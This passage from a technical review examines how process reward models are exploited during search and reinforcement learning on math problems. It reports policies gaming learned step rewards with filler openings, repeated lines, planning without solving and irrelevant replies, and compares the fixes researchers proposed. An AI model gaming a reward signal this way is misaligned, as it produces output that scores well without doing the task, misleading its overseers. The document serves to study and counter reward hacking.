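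Best-of-K policies are a convenient family of provers. The base policy gets K attempts, and the prover succeeds if any of them is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. Suppose q is 0.1 after one candidate step and 0.2 after another. With K = 4, the prover's chances are 0.34 and 0.59, so the gap between the steps grows from 0.10 to 0.25. With K = 32, the chances are 0.97 and nearly 1, so the gap shrinks to 0.03. In the experiments, K = 4 worked best for search. For the largest base policy, a smaller model was a better prover than the base policy itself.

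Setlur and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. Each step's score was the base policy's estimated chance of success plus a weight α times the prover's progress. Beam search with these scores was more than 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM, and it reached the same accuracy with 1.5 to 5 times less compute. In reinforcement learning, the combined reward raised accuracy by 11% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 15% for the 9-billion one. Both were more than 7% more accurate than models trained with an ORM alone, and the smaller one matched its ORM-trained counterpart with about a sixth of the training samples.

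None of these figures measures repetition, and the combined score still includes a raw estimate of success, so a closing remark can outscore a step that makes progress. Suppose α is 0.5, the value used in search for the two smaller models. A closing remark after a finished solution might score 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.90. A step that raises an unfinished solution's estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6 might score 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 if the prover's chance rises by the same amount.

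The best direct evidence on filler comes from training runs in which Setlur and colleagues replaced the prover's progress with its raw chance of success in the reward. The policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A strong prover can still succeed after that line, so the line earned a positive reward even though it brought the solution no closer to an answer. This happened in several runs. One of the printed solutions says that 25 club members can form 104,005 four-person committees, when the right number is 12,650. Another correctly simplifies the sum of five consecutive integers to 5n + 10. The policy repeated the same opening across problems, but the printed solutions don't repeat steps within an answer.

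Setlur and colleagues nevertheless argue against penalising every step that looks useless. They write that a language model may need "trivial or repetitive intermediate steps", and sometimes even incorrect ones, to find the right answer. A solver might restate the given quantities before choosing an equation. A progress reward credits such a restatement only if it makes the prover more likely to succeed, whereas a filter that deleted every repeated line would remove the useful ones too. The argument is plausible, but they offer it as motivation and don't test whether removing such steps lowers accuracy.

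### Noise, baselines, discounting and length limits

The cancellation is exact only for the verifier's own scores, which contain errors. If the errors in two neighbouring scores are independent and typically about 0.05, the error in their difference is typically about 0.07. A filler step that changes nothing then earns a small random reward or penalty. The errors cancel over a whole solution, except at its two ends, but a search that keeps the best of many noisy candidates will tend to pick filler that happened to earn a reward. Jia and colleagues allow for verifier error in their guarantee, and the loss they permit grows with the number of steps.

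Training algorithms also subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, and this can matter as much as the choice between rewarding values and rewarding changes in value. Setlur and colleagues note that the two rewards would produce identical updates if each update could cover every possible next step. The value before the step is the same for all of them, so subtracting it can't change their order. In practice the policy samples only a few steps, and without a good baseline a positive reward reinforces whatever was sampled, including "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". *TACO* (2026), which rewards tool-using language models for changes in their chance of success, takes its baseline from a group of sampled responses. Because of this, and because its estimates of success are approximate, it uses the shaping theorem to justify the form of its reward but claims no guarantee for the full system.

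Discounting penalises filler to some extent. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for the right answer is worth about 0.90 if it arrives ten steps later. *TACO* uses γ = 1, so the delay does not reduce the reward's value.

A length limit penalises filler only when it comes before the answer. Setlur and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens in their training runs, so a policy that kept restating the question would run out of room. An accurate estimate of success should fall as the remaining room shrinks, but a verifier that receives only the problem and the text so far has no direct information about the limit. It may still give a restatement a high score in the last round of a search, when no steps remain to make use of it.

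## Experiments that increase search while the model stays fixed

If a search selects text that the verifier overrates, a larger search should select more of it. Researchers can test this by drawing more candidates while keeping the policy and verifier fixed. In several such experiments, accuracy rose at first and then stalled or fell below the accuracy of simpler methods. That pattern alone doesn't show that the search selected repetitive text, because selecting concise but wrong solutions can also lower accuracy.

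### Beam search against best-of-N

Snell and colleagues ran the founding experiment of this kind in 2024. Their policy was PaLM 2-S*, which is far behind current models. They tested it on 500 problems from the MATH test set with budgets of up to 256 sampled solutions per problem, and compared best-of-N with two settings of beam search and three of lookahead search. One beam-search setting drew four continuations from each surviving partial solution, and the other drew √N, where N is the budget (so 16 at most). They scored each solution by the verifier's score for its last step, which had worked better in their tests than the minimum or product of the step scores.

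Beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it was often the less accurate of the two. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget.

Snell and colleagues then divided the problems into five equal groups by difficulty, which they measured by how often the policy was right across 2,048 sampled solutions to each problem. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, but best-of-N did not. Beam search consistently beat best-of-N on the third and fourth groups. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

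They take the decline on easy problems as a further sign that the search was exploiting the PRM. The PRM already judges most solutions to easy problems correctly, so they argue that further search mainly amplifies any misleading features it has learned. On harder problems, the PRM's guidance is more useful because the policy seldom finds a right solution on its own.

Lookahead search's poor results are weak evidence for this explanation. Snell and colleagues suggest that lookahead, as the most powerful search method, exploited the PRM most, but they also point to the extra samples it needs. Looking three steps ahead takes four samples per candidate, so a budget of 256 samples allows only 64 beams. Comparing it with beam search at 64 beams would separate the two causes, because if lookahead still did worse, the extra samples couldn't be the reason. But Snell and colleagues compare the methods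 at equal total budgets, and their breakdown by difficulty covers only beam search and best-of-N.

The decline on easy problems is better evidence of exploitation. Using more compute per candidate makes a method less efficient, but it can't make the method less accurate as its budget grows. Another possible cause is that shared early steps leave beam search with fewer independent attempts to vote on the final answer. That could explain why beam search trails best-of-N at a given budget. It explains the decline less well, because beam search keeps more partial solutions as the budget grows. With four continuations per survivor, it keeps one per round at a budget of 4 and 64 at a budget of 256. Some form of exploitation therefore seems likely, but the decline doesn't show whether the PRM overscored filler, overly short solutions or plausible errors.

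### Choosing the method by difficulty

Since beam search helped on some problems and hurt on others, Snell and colleagues tried choosing the search method by problem difficulty. They found the best search setting for each difficulty group on half of the test problems, applied it to the other half, and then swapped the halves. With 16 samples per problem, this approach nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-N with 64.

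A deployed system can't sort problems by how often the policy is right, because it doesn't have the answers. Snell and colleagues therefore also sorted them by the PRM's average score for the same 2,048 solutions. This worked about as well at small budgets but lost some of its advantage at large ones. They didn't count the compute used to generate those 2,048 solutions, which is eight times the largest search budget, so the reported saving holds only if a system can estimate difficulty with much less compute.

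### Search that discards viable solutions

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found a similar reversal with newer policies, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and MATH. They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the policy writes many independent solutions. One of their two verifiers was a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels. The other learned only from final answers, like an ORM, but also scored partial solutions.

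They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. On GSM8K, search guided by the PRM led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points with one finished solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the outcome-trained verifier at only four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Search fell behind even though it generated far more text, drawing eight candidate steps for every one it kept.

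The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower DeepSeekMath's coverage was with search than with repeated sampling, at each of the five difficulty levels of MATH.

| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome-trained, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Outcome-trained, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
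| PRM, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

The losses at 32 solutions are generally larger on harder problems, whereas Snell and colleagues found that search hurt results on easy ones. The difference probably comes from measuring coverage, which counts a right answer even if nobody could pick it out from the wrong ones. On a hard problem, one of 32 independent attempts may be right by luck. Repeated sampling keeps that attempt and search may discard it, but best-of-N might not have chosen it either. On an easy problem, almost any method produces at least one right answer, so coverage can't differ much between methods.

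The losses also grew on unfamiliar problems. Search guided by the outcome-trained verifier trailed by 23.9 points on Level 5 problems when the training data included that level, and by 32.8 points when Yu and colleagues left it out.

To find the cause, they traced failed searches that used the outcome-trained verifier and kept 8 of 64 candidates per round. They had the policy finish each candidate several times, and counted the candidate as viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the policy and problem set, the policy had written viable candidates at some step but the verifier had ranked all of them too low to be kept. In the remaining failures, the policy had written no viable candidate at some step. One lucky completion is enough to make a candidate count as viable, as with the hard estimate used for step labels, so the method probably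 overstates the share of failures caused by the verifier.

Drawing more candidates at the first step produced a viable one for more and more problems, but the verifier's success in keeping one barely improved, levelled off or even fell.

Yu and colleagues tested two ways of relying less on the verifier. The first draws the candidates that survive each round at random, favoring higher scores. At the highest randomness setting, a candidate scoring 1 was only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one scoring 0, yet this method kept a viable candidate more often than taking the top scores did, by 1.6% on GSM8K, 6.1% on MATH and 11.2% on unfamiliar problems. In the second method, the policy completes each partial solution once and the verifier scores the result. Using that score alone improved selection by 1.8% on GSM8K and 1.7% on MATH. Both tests measured only which candidates survived a round,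 so they don't show how much either method improves final answers.

### Selection among noisy scores

A verifier can be right on average and still overrate the candidates that a search keeps. Suppose every candidate has a true chance of success of 0.50, and the verifier's errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A single candidate scores 0.50 on average, but the highest-scoring of several candidates usually has a positive error. The second column of the table shows how the average highest score rises with the number of candidates, although all of them are equally good.

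| Candidates compared | Winner's average score, all worth 0.50 | Chance that one candidate worth 0.70 wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.60 | 82% |
| 16 | 0.68 | 59% |
| 64 | 0.73 | 38% |
| 256 | 0.78 | 22% |

In the last column, one candidate is worth 0.70 and the others are still worth 0.50. The better candidate wins less often as the pool grows, because each added candidate is another chance for a large positive error.

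This happens only because the pool contains a single good candidate regardless of its size. If one in every 16 candidates is good instead, the chance of picking a good one rises from 59% with 16 candidates to 80% with 64 and 93% with 256, even though the winner's score is still too high. Independent random errors therefore don't by themselves explain why accuracy falls as search grows.

Accuracy can fall as the pool grows if good candidates stay rare or if the verifier consistently overrates a certain kind of bad text. Suppose 1% of candidates contain an error that always gets the top score. A pool of four includes such a candidate about 4% of the time, while a pool of 256 includes one about 92% of the time, and the search picks it whenever it is there. The verifier could overrate confident wrong answers in this way as well as filler.

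### How wide a beam should be

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derived a limit on the useful number of candidates for the case in which only one is good. Let Δ be the good candidate's advantage in true quality and σ the standard deviation of the verifier's errors. Among n − 1 inferior rivals, the best score exceeds its true value by roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). Search stops being reliable when this exceeds Δ, which gives a maximum useful number of candidates of

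n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

In the example above, Δ is 0.20 and σ is 0.10, so the limit is about 8 candidates. Dalal and colleagues draw k continuations from each of k survivors, which makes k² candidates per round, so the widest useful beam would be 2. Halving the verifier's errors would raise the limit to nearly 3,000 candidates, or a beam width of 54.

The limit is conservative because beam search keeps several candidates, so the good one can survive without ranking first. There may also be more than one good candidate in practice. The approximation also overstates the errors in small pools. In the example, the average score of the best rival doesn't reach 0.70 until there are nearly 30 rivals.

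Dalal and colleagues tested beam widths of 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They compared a Math-Shepherd PRM with perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For perplexity, they selected the text that each policy itself predicted best. At width 1 there is no selection, so the two scorers should give nearly the same accuracy.

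| Policy | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The results fit the theory but don't test the formula closely. Δ and σ can't be observed directly, so Dalal and colleagues inferred each scorer's limit from the accuracy figures instead of predicting it beforehand. With the PRM, all three policies did best at width 4, the largest tested, so the experiment never reached the point where a wider beam does harm. Further testing would have taken a lot of compute, since one run at width 4 on a single subject took about a week on one GPU.

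The recommended way to choose a width is to run a small trial. If width 2 doesn't beat width 1, the scorer is probably too noisy for a wider search. Very small gaps between the top two scores are another warning sign. In one set of biology questions scored by perplexity, the gap was below 0.1 in 44% of 2,770 selections.

They also advise improving the scorer before widening the beam. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) still lists reward quality and compute as the two main bottlenecks in tree search.

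### Errors that build up over many steps

Beam search selects candidates after every step and can't recover a partial solution it has discarded. Joo and Klabjan analysed how the risk of losing every viable candidate accumulates over these steps. If the search keeps one candidate per step, it fails when a non-viable candidate scores higher than every viable one. With a beam of width w, it fails only when at least w non-viable candidates do so, so a wider beam is safer but can still fail.

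A search must keep at least one viable partial solution in every round, so its chance of still having one after many rounds is the product of the per-round chances. If each round carries a 2% risk of losing the last one, the search still has one after 10 rounds 82% of the time, but after 30 rounds only 55% of the time. Drawing more candidates per round helps a weak policy find a viable step, but it also adds non-viable candidates that might score well by chance.

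This suggests that filler could reduce accuracy indirectly. A sound partial solution can still lead to the right answer after a repeated line, but the repeated line adds a round of selection in which the search could drop that solution. Joo and Klabjan don't discuss this possibility, and the size of the effect would depend on how often filler appears before the answer.

The risk probably varies between rounds. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that the correlation between a Qwen PRM's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search therefore uses the least reliable scores to make its first selections, which affect everything that follows.

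*PRM-BAS* (2025), which applies PRM-guided search to problems that combine text and images, responds to this by starting with a wide beam and narrowing it at each step. A good candidate is more likely to survive a bad score while the beam is wide, and narrowing the beam saves compute. The schedule wouldn't obviously prevent closing remarks, which appear when the beam is narrow and the PRM is most reliable.

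### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan's own remedy is to change which candidates the search keeps. They assume a verifier makes similar errors on similar text, so if it overrates one partial solution, it probably overrates near-copies too, and a beam full of near-copies can fail all at once. Their maximin search chooses the set of candidates with the highest total score after subtracting the largest combined error they consider plausible.

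For a set of m candidates with scores sᵢ, it maximises

Σ sᵢ − B √(Σ Kᵢⱼ),

where Kᵢⱼ is the similarity between candidates i and j on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second sum runs over all pairs in the set, including each candidate with itself. The similarities come from the PRM's internal representation of each text. B sets the size of the plausible errors, and the program estimates it from how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution.

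Suppose the search may keep two of three candidates. A scores 0.92, B scores 0.91 and C scores 0.80. A and B have a similarity of 0.9, while C has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Ordinary beam search keeps A and B. With an error size of 0.3, maximin search subtracts 0.3 × √3.8, or about 0.58, from A and B's total of 1.83, which leaves 1.25. It subtracts only 0.3 × √2.2, or about 0.44, from A and C's total of 1.72, which leaves 1.28. It therefore keeps A and C.

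With realistic numbers of candidates, checking every possible set would take too long, so the program builds a good set step by step and then swaps candidates in and out as long as doing so improves the result. With 16 candidates, this procedure added about 0.3% to the running time.

Joo and Klabjan tested maximin search with two small policies, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini, and a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year, at budgets of 16 and 64. Maximin search had the highest score in 10 of these 16 settings, tied for first in 4 and lost in 2. Both losses were with Phi. On GSM8K at a budget of 64, it scored 91.2%, against 91.4% for ordinary PRM-guided beam search. On the 2025 AIME at a budget of 16, it scored 2.2%, against 6.7% for a beam search that used only the policy's own probabilities.

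The reported average gain over ordinary PRM-guided beam search is 17% to 35%. These are relative gains, and the AIME problems dominate them. With Phi on the 2024 AIME, for example, accuracy doubled from 4.4% to 8.9%, which is little more than one extra problem out of 30. The relative gains average about 17% across all 16 reported settings. Without AIME, the average is 2.5%, or about 2 percentage points, which is still a useful improvement for so little computation.

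A further test added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH-500 problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1.0, accuracy fell by 12.7% relative to its starting level for ordinary beam search and by 1.4% for maximin search. This supports the claim that maximin search depends less on exact scores. But the noise was independent across candidates, so the test didn't reproduce the shared errors that maximin search is meant to withstand.

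Maximin search penalises similarity between candidates, so if two candidates both add "And we're done!" to the same solution, it will tend to drop one of them. It does not penalise repetition within a single candidate, and might even favour a solution that repeats its own lines if this makes it unlike the rest of the beam.

### Whether repetition caused the losses

None of these studies reports how often its solutions repeat themselves. Snell and colleagues printed only a few examples of filler. Yu, Dalal, Joo and their colleagues measured accuracy, coverage or the survival of viable candidates, all of which can fall even when no solution repeats itself.

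Cinquin and colleagues come closest to testing for filler, because they measured solution length. They compared several kinds of tree search with best-of-N on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy and its matching PRM. Best-of-8 with the last-step rule reached 72.7% and the better version of beam search reached 71.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tree search returned solutions with fewer steps and fewer tokens than best-of-N did. Added filler would have made them longer, so it is unlikely to explain why tree search failed to do better here. But they tested only one policy at a small budget, and a shorter solution can still contain some filler.

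In the same experiment, best-of-8 reached 67.6% with the sum of the step scores, a scoring rule that favours length. That was about 5 points lower than with the last step's score. The loss could come from filler, long wrong solutions or both.

In Yu and colleagues' experiments, filler after a right answer wouldn't reduce coverage, since the answer would still count. Their search also favored non-duplicate steps and stopped after 10 steps on GSM8K and 30 on MATH, which would have limited some kinds of repetition. Coverage fell behind anyway, and filler could still have contributed if a padded wrong solution outscored a sound one making progress, or if repetition used up all the steps before the solution reached an answer.

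Researchers could test this directly by calculating Zhang and colleagues' repeat score for the chosen solutions at every budget and comparing it with the score for single samples from the same policy. Because the score misses filler with varied wording, they would also need to label a sample of steps by hand. They could then delete the filler, rescore the shortened solutions with the verifier and choose again. If accuracy recovered, that would show filler had been distorting the final choice. To measure the harm filler does earlier, they would have to block it during the search so that it couldn't take places in the beam.

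## Experiments that train the model on step scores

The evidence that a learned verifier can cause repetition is much stronger for training than for search. Three research groups trained policies on step scores and tracked the length or repetitiveness of the output, so their results show the repetition developing. Each group also changed how it converted step scores into rewards, which changed the output.

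### Paying for every step

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a learned verifier helps when the correct answers are already known. They trained a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A correct answer earned a verifiable reward with a weight of 5. In one run the model also received an ORM's score for the finished solution, and in another it also received a PRM's score after every step, with a weight of 1. The PRM was trained on labels produced with the Math-Shepherd method.

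The ORM made no difference, probably because it only estimated whether the final answer was correct, which the answer check had already determined. The PRM reduced accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 11.2% in the first pass through the training data and sharply increased the number of steps per solution.

One printed response, to a problem asking for the tenth term of a sequence, opens with five steps such as "Understand pattern." and "Establish formula.", which contain no mathematics but score between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps include "Step ready.", which scores 0.12, and "Step nothing.", which scores 0.13. The total reward was 146.42. Each step can earn at most 1, so even with credit for a right answer, the response must have had more than 140 steps.

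Gao and colleagues conclude that the PRM can't recognise meaningless repetition. Their example only partly supports this. The PRM badly overrates the opening steps, but it gives "Step ready." a sensibly low score of 0.12. The policy still had reason to keep writing such steps because any positive score adds to the reward. Forty-two of them together earn more than a right answer, and so do six steps scored at 0.9.

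They also padded a correct solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards. One version added nonsense such as "Step done.", another repeated a middle step, and a third repeated the final sentence. The first two padded versions had a much higher summed reward than the original, and a fixed penalty per step didn't correct this. With enough copies of the final sentence, the third version also scored higher than the original, both under the fixed penalty and when the rewards were divided by the number of steps.

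### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to cap the total score. Here, r_k is the PRM's score for step k, and K is the number of steps.

- Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so step k earns min(r_k − η, 0).
- Delta pays step k the difference r_k − r_{k+1}. The second-to-last step instead earns its full score, r_{K−1}, and the last step earns nothing from the PRM because the answer check already covers it.

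The table applies both to the baker's solution with two filler steps added. The threshold of 0.85 is only an illustration.

| Step | PRM score | Clip | Delta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 12 = 48 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 48 − 30 = 18 | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| The answer is 18 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| We're done | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 18 rolls are left | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for five steps | 4.45 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
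| Total without the filler | 2.65 | −0.05 | 0.90 |

The filler adds 1.80 to the reward under the plain sum and nothing under either remedy. Clip would also subtract 0.73 for a step like "Step ready.", because its score of 0.12 is far below the threshold.

Delta subtracts the next step's score rather than the previous one's, so its total telescopes to the score of the first step. The PRM rewards from step k onwards add up to r_k, so each step before the last gets credit for its own score and for the final answer, but not for any steps that follow it. This stops filler from accumulating reward, but neither Delta nor Clip stops the policy from preferring a filler step scored 0.90 to a useful step scored 0.80 in the same position.

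The next table gives accuracy on MATH, first when the policy always picks the most likely next token and then when it samples at random. Every trained version also received the verifiable reward.

| Added reward | Most likely token | Random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained policy | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| None | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| ORM | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| PRM, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| PRM with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
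| PRM with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| PRM with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Merely rescaling the PRM's scores to a standard range postponed the failure. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes but 12.4% after five.

Clip and Delta clearly prevent the collapse, but it is less clear whether the repaired PRM is worth using. Across six policies with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding it to the verifiable reward changed accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points when the policy always output the most likely token, and by +0.4 to +1.8 points with random sampling.

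Rewarding each step causes similar trouble outside mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes agents on websites that keep filling in form fields and never submit the form. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero partway through training mitigated this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, against 0.559 with outcome rewards alone, so this fix, like Clip and Delta, removed the harm but added little.

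*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports literal repetition in a model trained to write critiques. The model earned reward when its critiques resembled human ones, and late in training it wrote the same critique again and again. The fix was to tell the judge that compared the critiques to check for repeated arguments first. The judge therefore looks for repetition directly, whereas Clip and Delta only remove the incentive to repeat.

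### Summed rewards and the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame reward hacking on summing step rewards. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the total reward from that step onwards. Training with this sum still went wrong when they used a PRM, trained on Lightman's human labels, that gives wrong steps negative scores, so that adding filler doesn't automatically raise the total as it would if every score were positive.

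The paper shows a nine-step response from training, with three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. The planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution steps received negative credit. The PRM had scored one of them at 0.90, but the errors after it outweighed that score. Updating the model on these credits makes planning more likely and solving less likely.

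Their alternative, PURE, sets a solution's value to its lowest step score. If step w is the worst of n steps, step t receives

min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

In practice they multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, then add up the results as usual:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T).

As T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its reward. In the baker's example, the exact minimum is 0.80 with or without the two filler steps. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, adding the filler raises the total from 0.84 to 0.86. This increase is about a hundredth of the increase under the plain sum.

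Cheng and colleagues trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on summed rewards collapsed at update 25, even when a tenth of the problems also had verifiable rewards. By update 80, average accuracy on five test sets was around 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained policy. Training using the minimum instead of the sum remained stable for more than 200 updates.

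| Training reward for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | AMC23 | Average of five sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained policy | 71.8% | 47.5% | 39.5% |
| Verifiable rewards | 79.4% | 60.0% | 48.3% |
| PRM, minimum form | 81.8% | 60.0% | 49.3% |
| PRM, minimum form, with answers for a tenth of problems | 82.6% | 82.5% | 53.3% |

Training runs with a PRM reached a given accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% of the updates required with verifiable rewards. The advantage of the mixed reward in the last row is less certain because it comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. Without AMC23, the averages of the three trained versions are within one point of each other. The scores are also from each run's best saved checkpoint, so they don't show how a run ended.

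### Plans, giant steps and birthday wishes

The minimum form delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. When the PRM was the only reward source, its scores eventually rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. In the main run, this happened at update 270. Cheng and colleagues describe three hacks, each with a different cause.

Training on summed rewards produced responses that discussed how to solve a problem without solving it. When asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, a policy wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use and never calculated a value. The headings differ, so the response doesn't literally repeat itself, but it resembles the opening of Gao's example.

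Another policy put its whole solution into one step by no longer writing the double line breaks at which the program split text. In the printed example, the task is to find the median to the base of a triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. The response works at length without a double line break and arrives at √545 instead of the correct answer, 30. The cause was the baseline, the expected reward that the algorithm subtracts. It was calculated per step, so if two responses had the same total reward, the one with more steps received the larger deduction. Cheng and colleagues avoided this hack by averaging the baseline over tokens instead of steps.

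The last hack was an empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." Training on the PRM alone usually ended this way. The PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so the score doesn't depend on whether anything follows. A polite remark contains no error, and under the minimum rule further steps can lower the score but never raise it. In the main experiments, including verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems prevented this hack, since such a reply never matches the correct answer.

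### Repetition that passed the answer check

Verifiable rewards didn't always protect the policy. In another run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on both kinds of reward but doubled the PRM's share. They tracked how often responses hit the length limit and scored repetition based on matching passages within a response, counting any score above 0.2 as highly repetitive. This score is different from Zhang and colleagues' repeat score.

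Until update 360, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and training continued normally. At update 361, for the first time, some responses that the answer check accepted were highly repetitive or reached the length limit. By update 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. Each update was a single gradient step, so the collapse took at most five steps.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that these accepted but repetitive responses caused the collapse. The timing fits, and the mechanism is plausible, since rewarding a response that reaches the right answer somewhere but also loops reinforces the loop along with the answer. But giving such responses a reward of zero didn't help much, which they attribute to the policy switching to near-synonyms that the repetition score missed. The repetitive responses may also have been an early symptom of a collapse with another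 cause, such as the doubled PRM reward, and one run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In both cases, the answer check accepted the repetition and the PRM did not penalise it. Cheng and colleagues attribute the PRM's failure to its training data, which contained no such patterns.

### Rewarding the absence of a fatal error

Zhang and colleagues, whose method appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, built a step reward that is never positive. Conditional Reward Modeling predicts when a solution first goes irreparably wrong. The derivation takes four lines:

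1. Let h_t be the chance that step t makes the first fatal error, given that no earlier step has made one. After a fatal error, the solution can no longer reach the right answer.
2. The chance that a solution is still sound after t steps is then S_t = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_t).
3. Take log S_t as the potential in the shaping formula of Ng and colleagues, with no discounting.
4. Step t then earns r_t = log S_t − log S_{t−1} = log(1 − h_t).

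Since h_t lies between 0 and 1, the logarithm is never above zero. Suppose the baker's three steps have error chances of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01. Their rewards add up to −0.08, which corresponds to a 92% chance that the solution is sound. Ten filler steps with an error chance of 0.01 each lower the total to −0.18, which corresponds to 83%. Filler can never raise the total, and it leaves the total unchanged only if the verifier is certain that the filler is harmless.

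The potential-based form doesn't provide the protection by itself, because the shaping theorem assumes a true reward as well. Zhang and colleagues' runs without verifiable rewards have no true reward, so the policy maximises the verifier's final estimate of S. A very short reply also has few opportunities to lose points. The method therefore relies on the verifier predicting a high chance of fatal error for a reply that gives up.

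Training such a verifier requires labels for whether each solution is right and, if it is wrong, which step is the first wrong one. The Math-Shepherd data supply the location of that step. Training lowers h at every step of a right solution. For a wrong solution, it lowers the final S and raises h at the first wrong step. When the verifier was trained without the error's location, best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.0% with 8 candidates to 38.2% with 128, whereas with the location it rose from 53.0% to 56.6%.

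### Repeat scores over training

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems with different step rewards. Besides their own, they used an ordinary PRM, PURE, and PQM, a verifier that learns to rank steps.

With the PRM and PQM, the reward climbed quickly and responses became very long. The repeat score approached its maximum of 1, and accuracy fell. With the conditional reward, the policy avoided this pattern and its accuracy on MATH500 improved. This comparison is the most direct evidence that training on step rewards can cause repetition. The policy and the problems were the same, so a general tendency of the policy to repeat itself can't explain the difference.

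The table shows accuracy after training. For AIME 2024, it gives the number of problems solved out of 30.

| Training reward | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRM | 71.6% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 3 |
| PQM | 72.0% | 34.1% | 34.3% | 4 |
| PURE | 76.0% | 30.8% | 36.7% | 8 |
| Conditional | 77.8% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 13 |
| Verifiable | 76.2% | 38.6% | 38.0% | 9 |
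| PURE and verifiable | 82.4% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 7 |
| Conditional and verifiable | 80.4% | 43.0% | 42.1% | 10 |

On AIME 2024, the conditional reward leads PURE by almost 17 percentage points, but that is a difference of only five problems. Adding verifiable rewards lowered its result from 13 problems solved to 10, which is hard to explain except as noise. MATH500 is a better guide because it has 500 problems. On that benchmark, the conditional reward leads the PRM by 6.2 points and PURE by 1.8 points, or nine problems.

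The lead over PURE also depends on the set-up. Cheng and colleagues' own experiments reached 81.8% on MATH500 from the same starting policy, using a PRM trained on human labels and selecting the best checkpoint. They measured the untrained policy at 71.8%, almost the same as the 71.6% in the table for the PRM run. Since Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed during that run, the 71.6% probably comes from an early checkpoint and understates how far accuracy eventually fell.

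### The same verifiers in beam search

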